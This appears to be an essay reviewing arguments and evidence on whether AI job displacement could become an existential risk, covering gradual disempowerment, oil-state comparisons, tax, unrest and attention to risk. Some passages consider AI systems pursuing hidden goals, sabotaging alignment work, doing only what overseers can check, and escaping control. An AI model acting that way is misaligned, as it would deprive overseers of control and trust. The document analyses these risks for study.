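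People who aren't needed for work can also have some power through their votes. Retired people in many democracies receive substantial pensions, even though few employers want them back, and politicians are afraid to cut those pensions because retired people vote. But today's pensioners live in countries where most other adults work and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody did.

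### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a ruler funded by oil has little reason to build schools, since an educated public adds nothing to the oil revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive for governments and companies to invest in people in the same way. They propose tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

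Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better than either, with a national fund worth over $300,000 per person, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

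Drago and Laine think AI would make both ways out harder. An oil state still needs engineers, officials and soldiers, but advanced AI and robots might replace them too. If a government could detect every plot and send drones against every uprising, the threat of revolt would no longer be credible. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

The comparison can't settle what AI would do. Norwegians still work, and about 70% of their government's revenue comes from something other than oil, so Norway doesn't prove that people can keep power once nobody needs their labour. The countries that resource wealth harmed don't prove much about countries that were already rich and democratic. Economists also disagree about the resource curse, and one reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account entirely. Drago and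 Laine cite research that most countries became less democratic after finding oil but that those with strong democracies escaped the damage. The most useful lesson this suggests is that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

In the intelligence curse, the people who run governments and companies keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. This could still be existential if it were permanent, and Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different outcome, in which nobody is left in control.

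### Could people keep control as owners and voters?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. If human labour became worthless, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more of them so cheaply that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects power to concentrate in the hands of a few large owners of capital, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from humanity as a whole losing power.

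Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument by Rudolf Laine about inequality. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return on their investments. A person who starts with a tenth of a neighbour's wealth will always have a tenth as much, because people can no longer catch up by working or founding a company. Humans still own assets in this scenario, but most people own almost none.

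Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks owning capital would not protect even the owners. The European aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlling politics. Within one or two centuries it was a minor force at best. Most of the growth had come from factories and railways, and much of the gain went to newcomers who had started small. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of everything, but nobody can invest in companies that don't exist yet, and founders whose companies grow fast may not need the money.

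Even small losses of wealth to AI systems compound. Suppose people own everything at first, and 1% of their share of the economy passes to AI systems in each round of investment. After one round people own 99%, after two 98.01%, and after 69 about half. If they lose 10% of their share each time, they own less than half after seven rounds. Fast growth makes the rounds shorter. People could still get richer throughout, since a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy can be worth more every year. Beren expects living standards to rise during the transition, which could last decades or centuries.

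But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also human. Humanity's total share of wealth shrinks only if AI systems come to own property or control it in practice. Davidson sees no reason why competition would cause this, because an owner can stay competitive by letting an AI system make as much money as possible on the owner's behalf. Beren concedes that companies have little direct commercial reason to build AI systems that are independent of people. A ban on AI systems owning property would therefore prevent the loss of legal ownership, but it would do little about an owner who signs whatever the system recommends. Beren thinks people could lose practical control this way long before they lost legal ownership.

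Kulveit answered Davidson that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true. Another participant pointed out that someone who loses their savings now can still work and eat, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and in a fully automated economy everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This seems right, so wages protect people against political failure as well as providing income. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. That would spread ownership, but a government could still confiscate the investments.

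Kulveit also doubts that formal authority guarantees real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. One reader objected that it took force to reduce the power of English kings. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown, which gave later kings good reason to give way peacefully. On this reading, the history looks more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

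Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and they would have every reason to cooperate before it was too late. One of the paper's co-authors replied that some leaders might agree to let their AI systems do as they please after a century in exchange for staying rich and powerful until then, and that leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted. Neither side has evidence about how people would behave in that situation, though the current race between AI companies shows that awareness of a danger doesn't always lead to cooperation.

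Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the theory he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to believe whatever justifies the choices that competition rewards, and they prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that deliver a little value to their users and devote more than 99% of the resources to goals of their own. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but it still relies on AI that is partly misaligned. If alignment were solved, he guessed that all humans being disempowered would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

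In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although he argues that the history of technology is full of people who organised against it, changed its course or declined to use it. He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

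Jedlička is right that the slide isn't automatic. But his objection is most persuasive about the early stages, when employers and governments still need the people who are protesting. A drivers' strike, for example, stops a city's deliveries only if people still drive the trucks. Davidson similarly argues that a slow process gives society time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI. That time helps if people act while they still have some leverage, but the most visible harm may come after they have lost it.

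### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Many alignment researchers think that solving alignment would also solve this problem. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that the outcome it describes would not be plausible if developers could make each AI system follow their intentions at little extra cost, because people would ask their AI systems what was going to happen, learn that it was bad, and ask what to do about it.

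Kulveit answers that the most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments and will serve those institutions. A government's AI might serve the state as an organisation, while officials approve decisions they had no real part in making. Or it might serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting citizens. Kulveit assumes that institutions have interests apart from those of the people who run them. Bureaucracies often behave as if they do, but today they still need people to carry out their orders.

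Even an AI system that faithfully serves one person has to deal with that person's conflicting wishes. Someone may want to keep their influence over the future but also to avoid conflict, enjoy the present and never have their beliefs questioned. Another reader of the paper pointed out that an adviser could satisfy the immediate wishes and still lead the person to ruin. If the adviser overrides those wishes for the person's own good, the person is no longer fully in control.

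Part of this dispute is about the word "alignment". Kulveit agrees that the danger requires misalignment if "aligned" means that AI safety as a whole has been solved, but disagrees if it only means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts in a way that isn't egregiously bad. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the danger he fears can arise when systems have direct alignment with their operators but lack social alignment with everyone else. Ordinary alignment research would reduce the danger, since truthful systems could warn people in time, but it wouldn't determine whose instructions those systems follow.

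Davidson also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and in that time companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. He argues that these systems would either be aligned enough to solve the problem or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and the second case is the familiar danger of AI seeking power. He allows that some systems may fall in between, such as those that do only as much as their overseers can check.

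### How much work has to disappear?

All these arguments assume far more automation than anyone has seen. In his own essay on the intelligence curse, Drago expects the curse to begin once AI is widely available that is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity. He thinks the outcome could be settled within one to five years after that. Whittlestone lists similar assumptions: that AI will do most mental tasks better than people, that it will in fact take over most valuable work, and that people won't keep high-level control of it. She calls them debatable but not unreasonable.

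Some people who worry about extinction think that this much automation makes gradual disempowerment irrelevant. Another comment on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that AI able to run the entire economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of people, so there is little point in worrying about jobs. Yudkowsky's old objection to forecasts of mass unemployment was similar. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, but he thinks it would also raise the risk of a coup, because people who had already handed over the economy and the army would have less to resist with.

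AI may also leave plenty for people to do. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) draws on economic research showing that technologies which complement human skills can create new tasks and raise wages. It argues that researchers push AI towards replacing people by mostly testing how well it performs alone. A commenter on Whittlestone's essay argued that people with AI may find work nobody can yet imagine, since reading was not a human skill 10,000 years ago, nor programming 500 years ago, but feared that change would come too fast for people to adapt.

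New work would preserve people's power only if someone powerful would be worse off without it. Drago and Laine accept that many parents may continue to prefer human teachers, but doubt that anyone would have a reason to fund the schools. Parents without an income can't pay a teacher's salary. If the state pays, the teacher has a job but depends on the state's goodwill, much like someone receiving benefits.

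People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects the values of their human members. An editor who spends the day approving articles written by AI is still employed, but the AI may have chosen the articles' arguments. Employment figures would not reveal this loss of influence, but Whittlestone mentions AI's share of national income as one measure that might.

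Today's job losses are therefore weak evidence for or against this risk. A 22-year-old who can't find work in customer service has lost income and bargaining power, but humanity controls its future as much as before. Payroll data would look much the same whether AI was about to level off or to replace all workers.

### Where displacement becomes existential

Most displacement, including some that would be disastrous, is not an existential risk. If AI put 40% of a country's adults out of work, but elections still changed the government and the government could still regulate AI, the country would be in a terrible crisis from which it could recover. The crisis might weaken the state through unrest and falling trust. Displacement would then be a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

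Displacement becomes an existential risk when AI also takes over the roles people would need to reverse it, such as governing, enforcing the law, fighting wars and running large companies, and people have no realistic way to get those roles back. The number of jobs lost is a poor guide to this risk. If human decisions no longer mattered, people could be unable to recover even if they all had pleasant jobs, whereas a working democracy would still allow them to recover from mass unemployment.

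The published arguments that AI could permanently concentrate power in a few people are stronger than the arguments that all of humanity could lose power to well-behaved machines. Such a concentration of power, though the more likely outcome, would still be existential for practical purposes if those few people could never be removed, because nearly everyone would have permanently lost control of the future.

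For this extreme form of displacement, dividing the work between a welfare ministry and an AI regulator is not enough. Even if the ministry paid everyone generously and the regulator made sure that every AI system obeyed its owner, people could still lose the ability to change either policy. Somebody would also have to protect that ability, and should do so while governments and employers still need people. Public ownership of AI companies might help, but only if the public could control the companies it owned.

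## Does displacement weaken a government's ability to control dangerous AI?

Mass unemployment might leave a government less able to prevent another kind of catastrophe, even if the country could recover from the unemployment itself. Displacement would then be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarises his definition, which includes anything that leaves people less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might build or use weapons that could kill everyone.

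The main ways governments can control dangerous AI are to test models for dangerous abilities, license the most powerful ones, and agree with other countries on shared limits. Displacement could interfere with these by lowering public trust, causing unrest, shrinking tax revenue or using up officials' time.

### How much a risk factor could add

An invented example shows how a problem that never causes a catastrophe can still raise the risk of one. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if the government stays capable and 8% if something weakens it. Without much displacement, there is a 10% chance that the government will be weak when it matters. With mass displacement, the chance is 40%. The total risk is then:

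Without mass displacement: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%

With mass displacement: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 8% = 6.2%

Displacement adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk, about a sixth of its original level. Income support that kept the chance of a weak government down to 25% would bring the total risk to 5.75%, removing half of the increase, and a welfare ministry could provide it without any technical expertise in AI.

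The increase is how much displacement raises the chance of a weak government (30 percentage points here) multiplied by how much a weak government raises the risk (3 points). If a weak government raised the risk by only 0.3 points, displacement would add 0.09 points, and an AI regulator could reasonably ignore it.

The 5% and the 8% also have to apply to the same AI models under two different governments. More capable models would probably displace more people and be harder to control. Years with more unemployment would then be more dangerous even if unemployment had no effect on the government, and paying the unemployed would not make those years safer.

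### Trust and participation

People who lose their work to AI, or expect to, may decide that the political system isn't protecting them and stop taking part in it. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) examines this using a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even when the analysis controlled for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

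The average answer was only slightly pessimistic. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports an average of 3.16 on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It dates the survey to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

A survey can't show whether fear for jobs lowers trust or whether distrustful people are gloomier about AI. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran the same preregistered experiment on 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future where AI replaces human labour, and others about one where it creates jobs. In both countries, the first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and was less willing to engage politically with AI's development.

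ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure for it. The study compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so part of the difference may come from the hopeful one raising trust. Reading a scenario is also a much weaker experience than losing a job, and its effect may wear off within days. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, notes that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism.

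In *We Were The Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that Western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. To separate the effect of robots from that of local economic troubles, they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries.

Other studies suggest that warnings about AI have less effect on the public. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a co-author told different groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who expected it soonest were not significantly more alarmed. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, but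 AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

If trust in government fell, it would probably affect testing least, because a small institute can examine a model without the public's trust. Trust matters more when the government acts on the results. If testers found that a model used by millions of businesses could copy itself to other computers, the government might order its withdrawal, and the company might say the tests were flawed. People who already distrusted the government might then side with the company and keep using the model. Distrust would also make it easier for an AI system to confuse the public about who is to blame, as in Christiano's scenario.

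Licensing depends more on public participation, because companies keep lobbying when voters lose interest. Voters who have stopped following AI policy are unlikely to notice an exemption deep in a long bill. Distrust could also make international agreements harder to reach, since other countries have less reason to accept limits if they expect angry voters to elect a government that will abandon the deal. But distrustful voters may still care about AI. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that people who expect AI to replace workers favour taxing and regulating it.

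### Unrest and authoritarian politics

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that displacement could start a cycle in which inequality and weakened democracy reinforce each other. If a few people receive most of the gains from AI while human labour loses value, inequality rises. The rich gain political influence, corruption and populism increase, and the public becomes more discontented. The weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, which rises further. Sudden, large-scale job losses could speed this up, and ordinary citizens might end up with little say in a lasting way.

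Their argument is about democracy in general, but it applies directly to AI because the people who gain influence would include the owners of AI companies, who would be lobbying over their own licences.

There is better historical evidence on how automation affects voting than on whether it weakens democracy. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump improved more on the 2012 Republican vote share in American local labour markets where exposure to robots had risen more. The pattern held when they compared places within the same state and controlled for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, giving her the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. They call this a back-of-the-envelope exercise and advise caution. The results in all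 three states were also very close, so many other small changes could have reversed them.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in Western Europe. It estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people supported radical-right parties more, even after controls for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. The gap in support between the most and least exposed people was a little over 3 percentage points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in northern France in 2002.

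These effects are meaningful, but neither study shows a government becoming less capable. People who vote out a government that failed them are using democracy as intended, and the new government may be stricter or more lenient about AI.

Unrest is a more direct threat to a government's ability to act. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) cites research linking England's Swing Riots of 1830 to threshing machines, and unrest in Brazil since the mid-1990s to labour-saving farm technology. But *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) suggests that what a government does in a slump can matter more than the slump itself. The study uses New York Times reports to count riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in a year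 when public spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it cut 5% or more.

Poor economic performance had a smaller effect than spending cuts. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, increasing the spending cut from 1% to 10% of GDP raises the expected number of incidents of unrest from an estimated 0.1 to 1 a year. If the cut stays at 1% and the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to 0.27. Tax increases had small effects. Most of the additional incidents were demonstrations, riots and strikes, not coups or assassinations, and the link appeared only in democracies.

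A government facing displacement controls its own budget, so it may avoid much of the unrest if it keeps paying benefits and covers the cost with taxes. The comparison is imperfect because the slumps in the data were mostly temporary, while AI might eliminate some jobs permanently.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a government that responds to the threat of revolt with force. In their theoretical model, workers live on wages and capitalists own the machines. As automation moves income from wages to profits, workers have more reason to revolt, and a successful revolt would take everything the capitalists own. Individual firms don't consider this risk when they buy machines. A state that serves the capitalists can limit automation, redistribute income to buy off the workers, or repress them.

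Repression costs a fixed share of the economy's output, but buying off the workers gets more expensive as automation advances, so beyond some point repression is cheaper. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression costs too much, the economy ends up with a repressive state and more automation than redistribution would have allowed. If the country starts as a democracy, growing automation eventually leads the capitalists to support a coup.

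The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions about cost and on the assumption that the state serves only the capitalists. Real governments have responded in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Mexico repressed workers when people feared that machines would replace miners, the United States found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil combined some repression with redistribution.

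An authoritarian government could shut down a data centre overnight without waiting for a court, but it may control AI worse in other ways. Testing only works if testers can report bad results, and officials who fear their ruler may hide a failed test of the ruler's favourite project. A government that relies on AI to watch its population would also be reluctant to restrict the companies that supply the AI. International agreements would be harder to verify if the government refused to let foreign inspectors into the data centres it used for surveillance.

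Milder unrest would mostly cause delay. A month of strikes might postpone a vote on licensing, but it wouldn't necessarily stop testers from doing their work.

### Tax revenue

Displacement could reduce government revenue even while the economy grows, because many governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion goes to wages and $400 billion to profits. The government takes 35% of wages and 15% of profits:

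35% × 600 + 15% × 400 = $270 billion

AI then moves $150 billion from wages to profits:

35% × 450 + 15% × 550 = $240 billion

The government has lost $30 billion just as more people need help. The economy would have to grow by 12.5% to make up for this, or the government could raise the tax on profits to about 20.5%.

In the extreme case, wages could lose most of their importance. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes today's output as Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is human labour. Once machines (M) can do everything that people can, the equation becomes Y = A F(K, L + M). Wages have risen so much since the Industrial Revolution because companies can't manufacture more people. If they could manufacture machines that do the same work, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of such a machine.

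Economic displacement would still leave money for governments to tax. Italo Colantone, one of the economists who studied robots and voting, told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so they produce resources that could fund redistribution. Taxing those firms may be difficult, because multinational companies can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe an international plan for a minimum corporate tax rate that would limit this.

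A shortage of money is unlikely to close a testing institute. Employing 500 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, less than a thousandth of the revenue in the example. A finance minister who has to find $30 billion will consider cutting pensions and hospitals first. The larger danger is that those cuts would cause the kind of unrest that Ponticelli and Voth measured.

Licensing is more vulnerable, because the government would depend more on revenue from the companies it regulates. In the example, profits' share of government revenue rises from 22% to 34%, or to 42% if the government raises the tax on profits to fill the budget gap. The higher tax fills the gap, but it also means the government would lose more revenue by refusing a licence to a large AI company. The companies would also have more reason to exploit this dependence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and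 Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture (gaining control over its own regulators).

Companies can also threaten to leave. When Australia proposed in 2021 that online platforms should pay for the news they carried, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. A government that needed AI profits to pay its pensioners might settle sooner and on worse terms, and might refuse to sign a treaty that limited those profits.

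### Officials' time

An economic crisis can also distract a government from less immediate dangers. In March 1932, during the Depression, Britain's cabinet dropped its rule that military planners should expect no major war for ten years, but said this did not justify higher defence spending without regard to the country's financial and economic situation. Serious rearmament began only some years later. Ministers had good reason to worry about the economy, but war turned out to be the worse danger.

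Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the main danger from robots that run on general AI models is the delay between their spread and the government's response, because the delay gives every other harm time to grow. Liu's example is Germany, where unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. Liu warns that slow institutions were only one of several causes of the political breakdown that followed.

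Liu is mainly concerned that slow governments make displacement worse. Displacement could also slow governments down, if officials dealing with layoffs respond more slowly to everything else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes both keeping society stable during automation and keeping control of AI as "wicked problems", which have no clear end point and can get new difficulties from each attempted solution. A government therefore can't finish dealing with one before moving on to the other.

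Most of the officials working on displacement would not be the ones working on dangerous AI. The two problems compete most for the time of the cabinet, finance ministry and legislature, which have to approve both sets of policies. Displacement may also take time from the few officials who understand AI well, if ministers ask them for forecasts of job losses every week.

A testing institute with a permanent budget and legal powers could carry on through a crisis. Licensing rules would fare worse if legislators had to update them each time AI changed. International negotiations would fare worst, because they often need the personal attention of heads of government. Governments could prepare by setting up the adjustment funds Liu proposes, which would support affected workers and regions automatically and leave the legislature with one less emergency bill to debate.

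### Would a weakened government control AI worse?

The evidence so far is mostly about whether displacement would strain governments, rather than whether that strain would make them worse at controlling AI. There are good reasons to doubt that it always would.

One reason to doubt that displacement weakens a government's ability to control dangerous AI is that public attitudes are a poor measure of what a government can do. About three quarters of Americans trusted their federal government to do what was right most of the time in 1964, but fewer than a third did by 1980. In between, the United States created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and signed its first agreements with the Soviet Union to limit strategic nuclear weapons. Distrust didn't prevent the government from taking on new technical responsibilities. The fall in satisfaction with democracy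 that Granulo and colleagues found might do just as little harm to AI regulation.

Crises also sometimes make governments stronger. During the Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, the United States created federal deposit insurance, a stock market regulator, and Social Security. Ponticelli and Voth mention that some economists think Western countries extended the vote to try to avoid revolution. If displacement led governments to build agencies that understood AI and could inspect companies, it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the invented example, if mass displacement left the chance of a weak government at 10% but led capable governments to cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the overall risk would fall from 5.3% to 4.4%.

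The Depression led the United States to create new agencies, but it also helped destroy German democracy, so an economic crisis can strengthen a government or help bring it down. The American agencies dealt mainly with the Depression itself. Today's equivalent might be an agency that tracks layoffs and pays benefits, which wouldn't help much with a model that escapes from its developer. A government facing fast-moving AI might also lack the years that governments in the 1930s had to experiment.

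The most serious weakness in the argument is that none of these studies tests its last step, that riots, votes or distrust make a government worse at controlling a dangerous technology. Ponticelli and Voth count riots, Frey and colleagues count votes, and Granulo and colleagues ask people about their trust in democracy. The size and direction of the 3-point difference in the example are therefore guesses.

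Older technologies could provide some evidence. Researchers could check, for example, whether inspectors visited nuclear plants less often or missed more faults in countries going through mass unemployment or severe budget cuts. If inspections continued as normal, that would suggest established safety agencies can keep working through a crisis. The finding would be weaker evidence about AI, because many of the rules and agencies don't exist yet and a government under strain would have to create them.

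The argument also assumes that a capable government would use its abilities to control AI. A country with excellent tax collectors and high public trust but no interest in licensing powerful models has little control over AI, so displacement can't weaken that control much. For that country, both figures in the example might be 8%, and preventing unemployment would do nothing for AI safety until the government decided to act.

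## Does worry about jobs help or hinder action on catastrophic risk?

Whether a government restrains powerful AI depends partly on what its citizens worry about. Most people can imagine losing a job, but few have thought much about humanity losing control of AI. Fear of job loss could therefore give restraint public support it would otherwise lack. But it could also draw attention away from the less familiar danger, or fade once jobs are protected.

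### The distraction claim

The public argument about attention began with the complaint that worry about catastrophic risk distracts from problems such as job loss. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that such talk drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some critics added that technology companies gained from the distraction, since a government preoccupied with future machines might not regulate today's products.

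The claim is plausible because attention is limited. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software. But worry about one danger from AI might instead take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to look harder at AI's other dangers. Suppose a warning about extinction prompts a newspaper to run three more stories about AI each week. The warning is a distraction only if they replace the paper's stories about AI and jobs rather than, say, its reviews of new phones.

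### What frightening headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether individuals are distracted in this way. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

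The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for immediate harm. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants consistently thought immediate harms, including job losses, were more likely than existential ones.

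Participants in the experiments read only five headlines, so the results can't show what years of news coverage would do. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether fear of extinction displaces fear of immediate harms, not whether fear for jobs displaces fear of extinction. The answers could differ, because someone worried about next month's rent may have little patience for a danger that sounds remote, even if hearing about that danger wouldn't stop them worrying about the rent.

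Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so others could partly check the reverse effect by testing whether people who read about immediate harms became less concerned about extinction than the control group. Such a result would be a warning sign, but it would not isolate the effect of job fears, because those headlines covered immediate harms in general.

### Attention in politics

Politicians and campaign groups may compete for attention even if voters hold both worries at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

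The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the groups that influence policy, and he doesn't think either has happened. He thinks campaigners against AI's present harms and campaigners against catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, although they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

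He starts with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came five months after the statement on extinction. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers. Funding for work on present harms also continued that year. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million, more than its three previous grants combined. The disadvantage of combining the subjects in one order was that President Trump ended the provisions on both workers and powerful models when he revoked it in January 2025.

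Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit better supports the critics' case. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes could better deal with problems such as mass automation. This division of labour was reasonable if those processes were dealing with automation, but otherwise it was a distraction.

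Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers extinction the greater danger, argues that the two worries usually reinforce each other, because explaining one danger of AI doesn't normally make the others seem less frightening. He also thinks most measures against one kind of harm are helpful or neutral for the other, except when they draw on the same limited budget. He concedes that political opponents often pick out the weakest concern on a list and ignore the rest, and he suspects this has hurt the campaign against extinction more than the campaign against present harms. By his account, arguments about AI ethics made "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration, so officials who might have listened to warnings about catastrophe first had to be persuaded to hear them.

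That example is about bias and ethics, and job losses may not be as partisan an issue. But it suggests why the reverse direction should be tested separately. A halt to frontier development would prevent some displacement, because companies couldn't replace workers with models that nobody had trained. Protecting workers from today's AI would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, so people who fear for their jobs may get what they want and stop pushing for action on AI while most of the catastrophic risk remains.

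### Does fear for jobs become a demand for restraint?

Fear for jobs does more to help prevent a catastrophe if it makes people want to restrain AI than if it only makes them want compensation. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished experiment from 2025, Massimo Anelli and three co-authors showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected, and presumably raised, support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but did not affect support for ordinary redistribution. These workers seem to have wanted restraints on AI more than compensation, which matters for whether payments could soften opposition to AI.

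Battiston and colleagues looked instead at political messages about the whole economy. They ran their experiment in October and November 2024, as part of the survey of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians that found little polarisation over AI. In the group that read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Everyone else first read a statement by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

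The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic one reduced their willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation, and they think this helps explain why party leaders had said so little about AI.

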